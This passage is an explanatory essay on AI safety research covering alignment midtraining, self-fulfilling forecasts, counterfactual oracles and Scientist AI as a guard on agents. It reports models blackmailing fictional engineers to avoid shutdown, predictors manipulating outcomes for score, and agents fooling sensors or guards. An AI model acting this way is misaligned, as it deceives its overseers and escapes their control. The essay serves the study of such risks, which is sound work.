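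Tice and colleagues found a more lasting effect. After identical further training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read only ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had also read about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs also behaved better than the one that had read only ordinary text. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

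In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. Researchers added about 340 million tokens of good or bad examples between pre-training and reasoning training, and left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the result. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good examples and those trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tasks in which the model acts as an agent, average scores didn't differ significantly. The stories may have done more to draw attention to the subject than to influence which choice the AI made.

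Anthropic is more positive about this kind of training. In earlier tests, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers believe the cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour even in very different tests. Silicon Canals notes that this explanation for the blackmail is a hypothesis, and that later models may have read about the blackmail test during training.

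In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training cancels such lessons. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, and trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about a charter for doing this fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When a test forced the model to choose between the two, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

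Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The setting is simple, and the researchers ran most versions only once, but the drop is large enough to suggest that developers can't rely on the effects of good stories to last through even slightly faulty later training.

That is bad news for chatbots and agents, but it matters less for a conditioned predictor, which might have no such later training. The results of Tice and colleagues before further training are more relevant, because they show that a small share of the training text can change what a model predicts an AI will do. In the worked example, this could lower the one-in-five share of hostile AIs. The stories wouldn't have to be true to help, because the danger depends on which AI the model predicts, not on which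 AIs exist.

A very capable predictor might not be so easy to influence. Hubinger and colleagues note that if developers filter the training data to make a condition look plausible, the model may learn to predict the filtering instead. It could also recognise that developers had added a million cheerful stories, and keep predicting hostile AIs based on the rest of its training data. Hubinger has also remarked, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), that the problem may become far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs, because existing text about those is much more negative. None of these experiments tested a model on work beyond human ability, so they don't show what kind of author it would predict for such work.

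## What if a prediction changes what it predicts?

People who ask a predictor about something important will act on its answer, whoever the model was predicting. The argument that prediction is a safe objective depends on forecasts having no effect on outcomes. If they do, a system optimised for logarithmic score can improve its score either by working out what will happen or by using its forecast to make something predictable happen.

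A forecast that affects what it predicts is a *performative prediction*. It can be perfectly accurate and still useless. If a shop forecasts sales of 100 loaves and so bakes only 100, it will sell 100 even if 200 customers each want one.

### The forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a bank will default this year, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. A forecast is self-consistent if publishing it makes it correct. In this example, three different forecasts are self-consistent.

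| Published forecast | How depositors react | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nearly all leave their money in the bank | −0.098 |
| 50% | Many withdraw | −0.693 |
| 99% | Nearly all withdraw at once | −0.056 |

All three forecasts are honest, but an AI that chooses whichever scores best will publish 99%, and the bank will then almost certainly fail. The AI chooses 99% because the score favours forecasts close to certainty, and 99% is closer to certainty than 2%. If the calm forecast had been 0.5% instead of 2%, it would have scored −0.031 and the AI would have published it.

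Depositors can't easily protect themselves, because even if they all want the bank to survive, anyone who reads "99%" is better off withdrawing. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a predicted fall in share prices. They also worry, more broadly, that a system rewarded for accuracy will favour predictable worlds, and dead people are easier to predict than living ones. If readers refused to act on forecasts that looked catastrophic, the system would have a reason to find futures that are predictable and also look good to people, who are poor judges of the distant future.

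### Perverse donors and strange profits

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) introduced many AI safety researchers to the problem. It is about a forecasting machine that is supposed only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. For example, when it predicts that stocks will rise, the prediction makes them rise.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Predicting perverse donors* shows how far such a forecast can move an outcome. Before handing over a cheque for £1 million, a donor asks the recipient to predict the amount, then changes it to £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million, so the original amount affects neither outcome.

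Armstrong accepts that real donors are rarely like this, and that most outcomes would be much the same with or without a forecast. He sees more danger in forecasts that prompt people to try something new. If an AI tells the owner of a profitable company to expect no profit next year, the owner may close the company, and the forecast comes true. In another example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT when split into numbers and converted to letters (19 is S, 21 is U, and so on). An owner who read this as a suggestion to build a superintelligence, and did so, might then make exactly that much.

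A pivotal act is also something new, and its planners want the predictor's answers to have very large effects. Even a simple warning system can go wrong when its forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose a developer asks for the probability that launching a new AI will cause a catastrophe, and cancels the launch if the answer is above 5%. If the true risk of launching is 90%, no forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast above 5% prevents the catastrophe and any lower one allows a launch that will probably cause it. An AI seeking the best score reports slightly more than 5%, which scores about −0.051 because the launch doesn't happen.

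That result is good for the developer. But if the true risk is only 1%, an honest forecast earns −0.056, so the AI again does better by reporting slightly more than 5%. The developer gets the same answer for a lethal system and a fairly safe one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that keep themselves from coming true. Scoring the AI on accuracy doesn't reward such predictions.

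### When the best report is false

Perdomo and co-authors introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 to describe machine-learning models that change the data they predict. They distinguished a prediction that scores best when its influence on outcomes is counted from one that scores best given the outcomes it has already produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a probability forecast meets the second condition only if it is self-consistent.

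In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that proper scoring rules can fail to deter experts from manipulating yes-or-no outcomes. A simple class of alternative rules removed the incentive to manipulate in a model where the user can audit the expert, for example by demanding documents.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that an AI that maximises its score generally won't report a self-consistent forecast at all. Suppose 60% is the only self-consistent forecast, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by 0.3 points. The AI's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 60% gives an average penalty of 0.2400. The best report is 67.5%, which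 raises the true probability to only 62.25% but lowers the average penalty to about 0.2378.

This happens because a slight exaggeration barely reduces accuracy but pushes the event closer to certainty, which improves the score. The researchers proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, a best-scoring report between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent.

They also limited how wrong the report can be. Let *L* be the most that the outcome probabilities can move for each unit of change in the forecast. Let *G* be the expected score of an honest forecast, with *s* its steepest slope and *γ* its smallest curvature. Then

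error in the report ≤ *Ls*/*γ*

distance from the self-consistent forecast ≤ *Ls*/[(1 − *L*)*γ*], if *L* < 1.

For yes-or-no questions scored by squared error, these limits are as follows.

| Influence *L* | Largest error in the report | Largest distance from the self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 45 | no useful limit |

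In simulations, the worst cases reached these limits for *L* up to 0.5. With more influence, the error shrinks again because the outcome follows the forecast more closely. If the outcome moves exactly as the forecast does, every forecast is correct, and a score-maximiser chooses the outcome by reporting 0% or 100%. A pivotal use could come close to this, so an excellent record of accuracy shouldn't reassure the system's owners.

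Choosing a better scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules make accuracy matter far more for some probabilities than for others. With *L* = 1 and a maximum error of 0.7 percentage points, their rule makes accuracy about 130,000 times as important near 67% as near 50%. They proved that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar flaw. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

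### Does a language model have this incentive?

Pre-training doesn't reward a base model for influencing what it predicts, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it doesn't penalise the model for trying either. One model might ignore its own influence, and another might look for a prediction that stays true after people react to it. Both would score the same on old text and differ only when people began acting on their predictions. The training text also contains many examples of people considering how others will react to their forecasts, so a model could learn to do the same.

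Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways the behaviour could arise:

- The model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets might select models by how well their forecasts turn out.
- A model trained only on history might generalise in this way once it knows it can influence events.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that they use now.

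Selection can have this effect even if no model has any aim. Two forecasters might cover similar banks in different cities. One publishes a 2% chance of collapse and its bank survives, while the other publishes 99% and its bank collapses. A newspaper that compares their scores will keep the second forecaster, because its forecast was closer to the outcome.

Repeated use can also lead to a self-fulfilling forecast. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking a predictor the same question while it receives data that include its last answer. Each new forecast accounts for how people will respond to the previous one. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a bank run with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. If each new forecast equals the probability that the last one produced, forecasts that start at 55% fall towards 10%,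 and those that start at 65% rise towards 90%. The researchers consider this potentially safer than a predictor choosing the run for its score, but the bank still fails.

A model trained once on old text and then asked a few questions therefore probably has little incentive to manipulate anyone. The incentive becomes much more likely if developers reward the model for forecasts that people have acted on. But training without this incentive doesn't guarantee that the model won't manipulate people, and small tests can't show how it would answer if it expected its answer to change the world.

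### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to remove the incentive by design. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers a question about a measurable quantity *F*, such as next year's profit. A random event then decides what happens to the answer *o*. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure": nobody reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the real value of *F* and scores the oracle. The reward is

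*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule and *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Manipulating a reader earns nothing because the oracle gets no reward when it has readers. Its best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads it.

To demonstrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the actual profit to 7.8. A self-consistent forecast would be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when people did, because the network was predicting what profits would be if the forecasts went unseen.

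The most useful thing to ask such an oracle may be what a research team would write if it spent a year on a problem without help. In an erasure, the team does the work, and a program compares the result with the oracle's answer. The erasure rate doesn't change which answer is best, so in theory any rate above zero is enough, but in practice the oracle learns only from erasures. The table shows what it takes, on average, to get 50 scored answers if each question would take a team one year.

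| Share of answers that go unread | Questions people must ask | Answers people can read | Years of real team work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 49,950 | 50 |

At an erasure rate of 1%, people get 99 years' worth of predicted research for each year a team really works, which is well worth it if they have 5,000 suitable questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. That would make real erasures unnecessary, but the designers would need to be able to specify the system's world model in this way.

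A counterfactual oracle can't predict how a plan will turn out once people have read and followed it, because in an erasure nobody reads the plan. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Nobody can test a pivotal act that way without carrying it out.

### Short lists of answers

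Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. People always read its answer. The oracle must maximise only its reward for the current question, because several individually safe answers could combine into a dangerous message. Splitting a ten-bit answer between two five-bit oracles has the same risk if nobody can check the first half before asking for the second.

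This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it, but a one-bit answer can still ruin the bank. If "yes, it will default" causes a run and is right 99% of the time, while "no" calms depositors and is right 98% of the time, the oracle answers yes. The researchers therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

A low-bandwidth oracle can still help with choices that are hard to judge. For instance, people could ask it which of many research projects to fund, then fund both its choice and one picked at random, and reward it according to how much better its choice did. For a pivotal act, though, somebody would first have to include a workable plan among the options, and nobody could try two such acts side by side.

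### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each action people might take in response. Each prediction assumes that people take a given action, so it can't affect that action's outcome by changing what they do. But the predictions can affect which action people choose.

Suppose one rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving a bank and another has a 25% chance. If an AI reports both chances honestly, the owner picks the better plan and the AI's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the AI claims the better plan has only a 20% chance, the owner picks the other one, and the AI's expected score rises to −0.562 because that plan's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if a single expert makes the predictions and the owner always takes the plan that looks best.

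Hudson showed that using two or more predictors can overcome this if each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, a more predictable outcome would raise both scores equally, so neither would gain from it.

In the bank example, suppose both predictors claim that the better plan has a 20% chance. The owner picks the worse plan, and both predictors get a reward of zero. If one switches to the honest 50%, and the owner believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, the owner picks the better plan. The honest predictor then earns an average reward of 0.223 at the other's expense. Overstating a bad plan's chance fails too, because a rival can report the truth about it and win.

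The main theorem assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities, and that the owner takes the action with the best forecast from any predictor. In every equilibrium (where no predictor gains by changing only its own report), the owner then takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. All the predictors report the true probabilities for that action, though their reports on other actions may be somewhat inaccurate. With two predictors, choosing by the average forecast also works if the owner's preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

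Hudson also proved that a scoring rule treating outcomes alike can achieve this only if the rewards add up to a constant, such as zero, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. The owner can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

The experiments used a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and training directly rewarded a predictor for influencing the choice. Without competition, the model became better at predicting whichever action was chosen, but its overall accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. Competition also trained manipulation out of a model that had already learned it. This worked faster and more completely than removing the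 incentive alone, provided the competing forecasts differed slightly.

Hudson says the method still needs tests in more realistic settings and a theory for predictors with different information. The method also does not solve the SmartVault problem, because honest predictors would still give the best forecast to a plan that fools the camera.

### Which remedies survive a pivotal question?

The counterfactual oracle works best when people want a document, because research is still useful to them even though reading it changes what they do next. But a predictor trained this way learns only from work that a real team has time to finish, so it would have to generalise beyond its training to produce decades of research.

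The owners also have to keep their promise not to look. If they have only a few months' lead and an erasure hides the one answer they need, they will be tempted to recover it or ask another predictor. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. When the stakes are higher, the oracle has less reason to predict that nobody will read an answer.

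Other developers' predictors cause a similar problem. Hubinger and colleagues note that a rival's model might predict what the first model would have said, and people might act on that prediction. Asking about the past avoids direct influence, but a model might treat its own existence as fixed and predict a history that leads to it. Models trained in similar ways might also predict that their answers will match. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think people probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AIs. This condition is stricter than excluding only hostile AIs, which was already hard to do.

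Joint scoring could help the owners choose between smaller steps whose results they can check within days. But forecasts about the pivotal act itself can be scored only if someone survives it. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of killing everyone. If the predictors are scored only when people survive, each gets the best score by forecasting a 100% chance of success.

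## Can a predictor be used to restrain AI agents?

A predictor could also serve as a check on the AI agents that companies are building anyway, leaving the decisive step to others. Before an agent acts, the predictor could estimate the chance that the action will do serious harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. Most of these forecasts would be about small steps that people would survive, so developers could check how accurate the predictor is.

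Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a predictor that could restrain AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it *Scientist AI*. It would learn to explain the world from data, whereas a chatbot learns to imitate people or please them.

### How Scientist AI would work

The system has two parts. The first, a *world model*, generates theories that could explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

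P(theory) × P(data | theory),

where the first factor halves with every extra bit the theory takes to write down. The second part, an *inference machine*, takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and gives the probability of *Y* averaged over all the theories:

P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ P(theory | data) P(*Y* | *X*, theory).

Ordinary training can produce a system that settles on one theory and ignores others that fit the data equally well. Suppose two theories fit equally well, and a drug is harmless under the first but has a 40% chance of causing liver failure under the second. A system that has settled on the first will report no danger, but Scientist AI would report a 20% chance of liver failure.

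Scientist AI would also estimate how likely a sentence is to be true, whereas a language model estimates how likely somebody is to write it. It would treat "someone wrote *X*" as an observation and the truth of *X* as one possible cause, alongside others such as the writer's wish to deceive. If this works, people needn't worry so much about which author the system is predicting, because its answer is a probability rather than somebody's document. They could also ask whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault instead of what the camera will show. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to help the system distinguish what is true from what people write, but nobody has built the system, so this is untested.

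No computer could add up every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. The researchers would train it partly on practice questions that the world model generates. They compare this to Go. Its rules fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large network and a lot of practice. Since the practice material is unlimited, more computing power should keep bringing the answers closer to the one correct probability. They think this would make the system safer as it grows, whereas agents become more dangerous.

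The network might still miss an important theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, where you would have to visit every spot on the map to be sure there wasn't another peak. If the missing theory is the one that predicts an action would be lethal, the system will be confident and wrong. So far, the training methods have worked only on short theories about narrow subjects.

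Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the predictor. The first is ordinary science, where it would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories and people would carry them out. The second is restraining AI agents. The predictor would consider every plausible reading of a safety rule, estimate the chance that an action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and reject the action if that chance exceeds a limit. The third is research into whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. An untrusted agent asked to do this research might hide a back door in its answer.

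### Keeping goals out

In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. Scientist AI would have plenty of the first, none of the second and little of the third, since it can only output probabilities. Several features of the design should keep it that way:

- Training uses a fixed set of data, so the system can't raise its score by changing the world.
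- Each question has only one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.
- People can ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle. A second copy of the system then judges whether it is safe to reveal the answer.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't follow a plan from one to the next.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down, so it gets less weight.

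The second feature fails when the premise of a question has zero probability, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero and any answer is as correct as any other. Bengio and colleagues would reject such questions, along with those whose premise is very unlikely. Doing so is sensible for a guard, but it would rule out many of the prompts that people might use to get a pivotal act from a predictor.

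The last feature depends on the honest theory being the shorter one, and the argument about authors in other universes casts doubt on that. Bengio and colleagues add that a network with limited computing power would have too little to plan a takeover on top of its other work. They consider both reasons incomplete and call for more research.

As a simpler short-term step, they propose fine-tuning an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. They admit this would not be perfectly reliable. They want to train the full version from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people might also have picked up human goals.

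Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero describes its aims as speeding up scientific discovery, overseeing agents and understanding the risks of AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip-maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. This suggests that the full system is still some way off and that the case for it remains mostly theoretical.

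### A limit on harm

The average over theories can hide a serious risk if most of the weight is on theories under which an action is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee instead acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. The remaining difficulty is deciding which theories should be represented on the committee.

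The rule ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one that has at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. The guard then uses the highest chance of harm under any theory the rule kept. Say an agent wants to install new software on a power grid, and the guard blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

| Theory | Weight after seeing the data | Chance of disaster |
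|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 4.9% | 30% |
| D | 0.1% | 100% |

The average chance of disaster is 1.9%, so a guard that used the average would allow the installation. With *α* = 0.01, the rule keeps A, B and C, the estimate is 30%, and the guard blocks the installation. With *α* = 0.1, the rule keeps only A and B, and the guard allows the installation. With *α* = 0.0005, the rule also keeps D, and the estimate is 100%.

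The guarantee depends on how plausible the true theory was at the start. Let *p* be its weight before any data came in. Because the true theory produced the data, its weight seldom collapses, and the chance that it ever falls below *δp* is at most *δ*. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so a theory with a weight of *δp* also has at least that share of its group. If *α* is less than *δp*, the rule will therefore keep the true theory at all times with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, and whenever it does,

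true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the kept theories.

In the example, *α* = 0.01 gives 95% confidence if the true theory started with a weight of 25%, since 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

No realistic theory of the world would start with a probability anywhere near 25%. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts at about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so *α* would have to be smaller still. The guard would then have to take into account theories like "everything has been fine so far, but the next new kind of action will be fatal", which fit all past data perfectly. It would block anything unprecedented, including every pivotal act. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems and suggest that a human mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

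The bound also assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, so the researchers hope to derive similar bounds from partial theories, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong. Developers need a source of data about harm, which the researchers leave to future work, but they don't have to write down an exact definition of it.

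### The exploding slot machine

The researchers tried their guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible lists. An agent learns about the list by pulling levers, and mostly pulls those it expects to pay well. But a payout above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game, so profit and safety conflict. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each guard.

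With a small *α*, the cautious guard prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost everything, so the agent earned very little. With a large *α*, the guard rarely stepped in and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guard that used the average over theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The experiment therefore shows that caution reduces what the agent earns more clearly than it shows any practical advantage of the rule.

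Even a guard with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per turn. Over 25 turns, that limit allows a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A project of 10,000 steps would need a limit of about one in a million per step to keep the total risk below 1%, and it's hard to believe anyone could estimate risks that finely for actions nobody has tried.

The cautious rule has an advantage over averaging when an agent could tamper with the sensors. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm happens and another predicts whether the sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work. An ordinary learner might settle on the second theory and predict no harm from disabling the sensors. A guard with a small enough *α* keeps both, so it can stop the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm. This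 partly answers the SmartVault problem, but once an agent has fooled the sensors, the false records count as evidence against the true theory.

An agent could also search for harmful plans that the guard wrongly approves. This is Goodhart's law again, with the guard's estimate as the proxy. The 2025 proposal therefore requires the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it watches.

### Guarantees and the British programme

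In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of designs with three components. A world model predicts an action's effects, a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier checks the action against both. The Bayesian bound is one way to build a verifier. Other verifiers might produce a formal proof, or a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the developers of any system above some level of risk to show that it is safe, as operators of critical infrastructure already have to.

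A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of the world model. Somebody might correctly prove that an AI can never overload a modelled power grid, but if the model leaves out the telephone network the grid's engineers rely on, there could still be a blackout.

Dalrymple also directed a programme called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. According to Nora Ammann, his successor, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* invited teams to work on the necessary machine learning from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

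ARIA cancelled that part before it began. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it would probably not have selected any team, because it expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. It has since put more effort into the programme's shared tools. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* named cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

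A simple program can check the proofs that commercial models produce, which reduces the risk of relying on those models. But people still have to get the world model and the specification right, which is more realistic for a microchip than for an agent that deals with governments and rival companies.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI could remain an adviser, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Google Maps has no reason to trick anybody into taking that route. A "tool AI" of this kind and an agent both calculate which action would best serve a goal, but the tool reports the action while the agent carries it out.

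A user could therefore easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the user could keep asking it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have a program carry out each answer, and feed the results into the next question. This loop would supply the memory and the goal that its designers left out. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers, but a user who controlled the system could switch that copy off.

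A tool could become an agent without anyone intending it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider all its owner's resources, and the most useful of these may be the AI itself. So the best plan could be to put the AI in charge. An owner who has asked for a way to stop all dangerous AI projects within four months may find that plan hard to refuse.

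*LLMs as a planning overhang* adds that good planners make agents more dangerous once someone connects the two. It considers whether people should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that the first influential agents are weak. It is too late to try this, because developers now train the same models to plan and to act as agents.

One reply in the forum thread *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* is that this danger applies to every approach, because anybody who knows how to build an aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. This is a fair defence of research on predictors, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to end the acute risk period, because ending it depends on what other people can do with the technology.

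### Will agents outcompete predictors?

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents even if nobody misuses them. His first reason is economic. If people take up half the time in a process, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. People may also eventually make the results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed computer assistance, human partners at first improved on the computer's play, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Customers also want results more than advice, just as somebody who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination without having to drive.

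His second reason is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own data needs much less of it. Locating a boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length takes roughly 1,000 random examples but only ten well-chosen ones, because each well-chosen example can halve the remaining range. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also always choose only to answer questions, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

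But much of what Gwern counts as action is harmless. A network that selects which part of a picture to examine more closely has not acquired a goal in the outside world. Scientist AI could also get many of the benefits of choosing its own data by proposing experiments for people to run.

The economic argument has held up better. Companies have used reinforcement learning to turn their predictors into agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to business sense and user demand. A guard has to keep up with agents in capability, even though it doesn't have to beat them in the market. If Gwern is right about learning, a guard that must be at least as capable as its agent will tend to fall behind. A less capable guard might be enough if checking a plan is easier than inventing one, as it is with proofs, but that is far from certain when the harm depends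 on how the whole world reacts.

### The developer who doesn't install it

A guard protects the world only from the agents it watches. Suppose 20 developers could each build a lethal AI. Without a guard, each has a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a very good guard cuts that chance by 99%.

| Developers with a guard | Risk of catastrophe in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
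| None | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 10 of 20 | 40% | 99% |
| 19 of 20 | 6% | 46% |
| All 20 | 1% | 10% |

The guard is well worth having, because it cuts the risk in the first year by more than 90% if 19 developers use it. But the acute risk period continues as long as the last developer doesn't use it, and the guard gives that developer no reason to start. That developer might even have a reason to stay out, if blocked actions and false alarms slow the others down.

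A guard also couldn't easily supervise an agent sent to stop the last developer by force. The guard blocks any action that violates its safety rules under any plausible reading, and destroying other people's hardware violates them under most readings. To allow this, the owners would have to raise the limit or write an exception, just when a wrong forecast would do the most damage.

Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures aren't enough and the world also needs laws and treaties. They add that these can't remove the danger completely, so humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one. Anyone who used their Scientist AI to design that agent would be planning something very close to a pivotal act.

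## Should anyone plan a pivotal act?

A plan for a pivotal act starts to affect the world years before anyone can carry it out, because the planners have to hire people, raise money and deal with competitors. Critch thinks these early effects are bad enough that no AI company should have such a plan. By 2022 he had heard dozens of people argue for one, and at least a dozen of those he had met were serious. Supporters argue that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy the other groups' hardware, because otherwise one of those groups will probably build an AGI that kills everyone.

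Critch agrees about the danger, but he would replace "the group lets" with "the world lets". The conclusion then no longer follows, because governments and other institutions could stop the dangerous projects. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that the technologists have to do everything themselves.

He would like humanity to have ways of disabling computers in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a state develops AGI recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build and use them. An AGI that recommends attacking other people's property might be deceiving its owners, and they would have no good way to tell.

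### Harm done before the act

A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force needs staff who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice this and stop cooperating. He also expects that as the company grows, new employees will voice ordinary doubts and their colleagues will question their loyalty. The chief executive would have reason to worry too, because someone willing to break property laws and cross borders for the greater good might decide that the greater good requires something else, and leave with the AGI on a memory stick.

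If a company planned a pivotal act, its rivals would hear of the plan from people who left. They would then fear for their physical safety as well as their business, which would give them a strong reason to try to get AGI first and take more risks to do so. If the company did get AGI first, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

These predictions can't be checked against a real case, because none of the leading laboratories seemed to hold this philosophy, according to Critch. One commenter doubted that the plan would make laboratories race much more, since they already have so many reasons to race. That seems right about commercial rivalry, but a company that expects an attack will do things it wouldn't do just to keep its customers, such as asking its government for military protection.

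Another commenter argued that the founders' intentions hardly matter, because whoever has an aligned AGI will ask it what to do, and it will talk them out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. But much of the harm Critch describes would occur in the years before the AGI exists. The argument also assumes that the owners can trust the AGI's advice on such a large decision.

### The AI immune system

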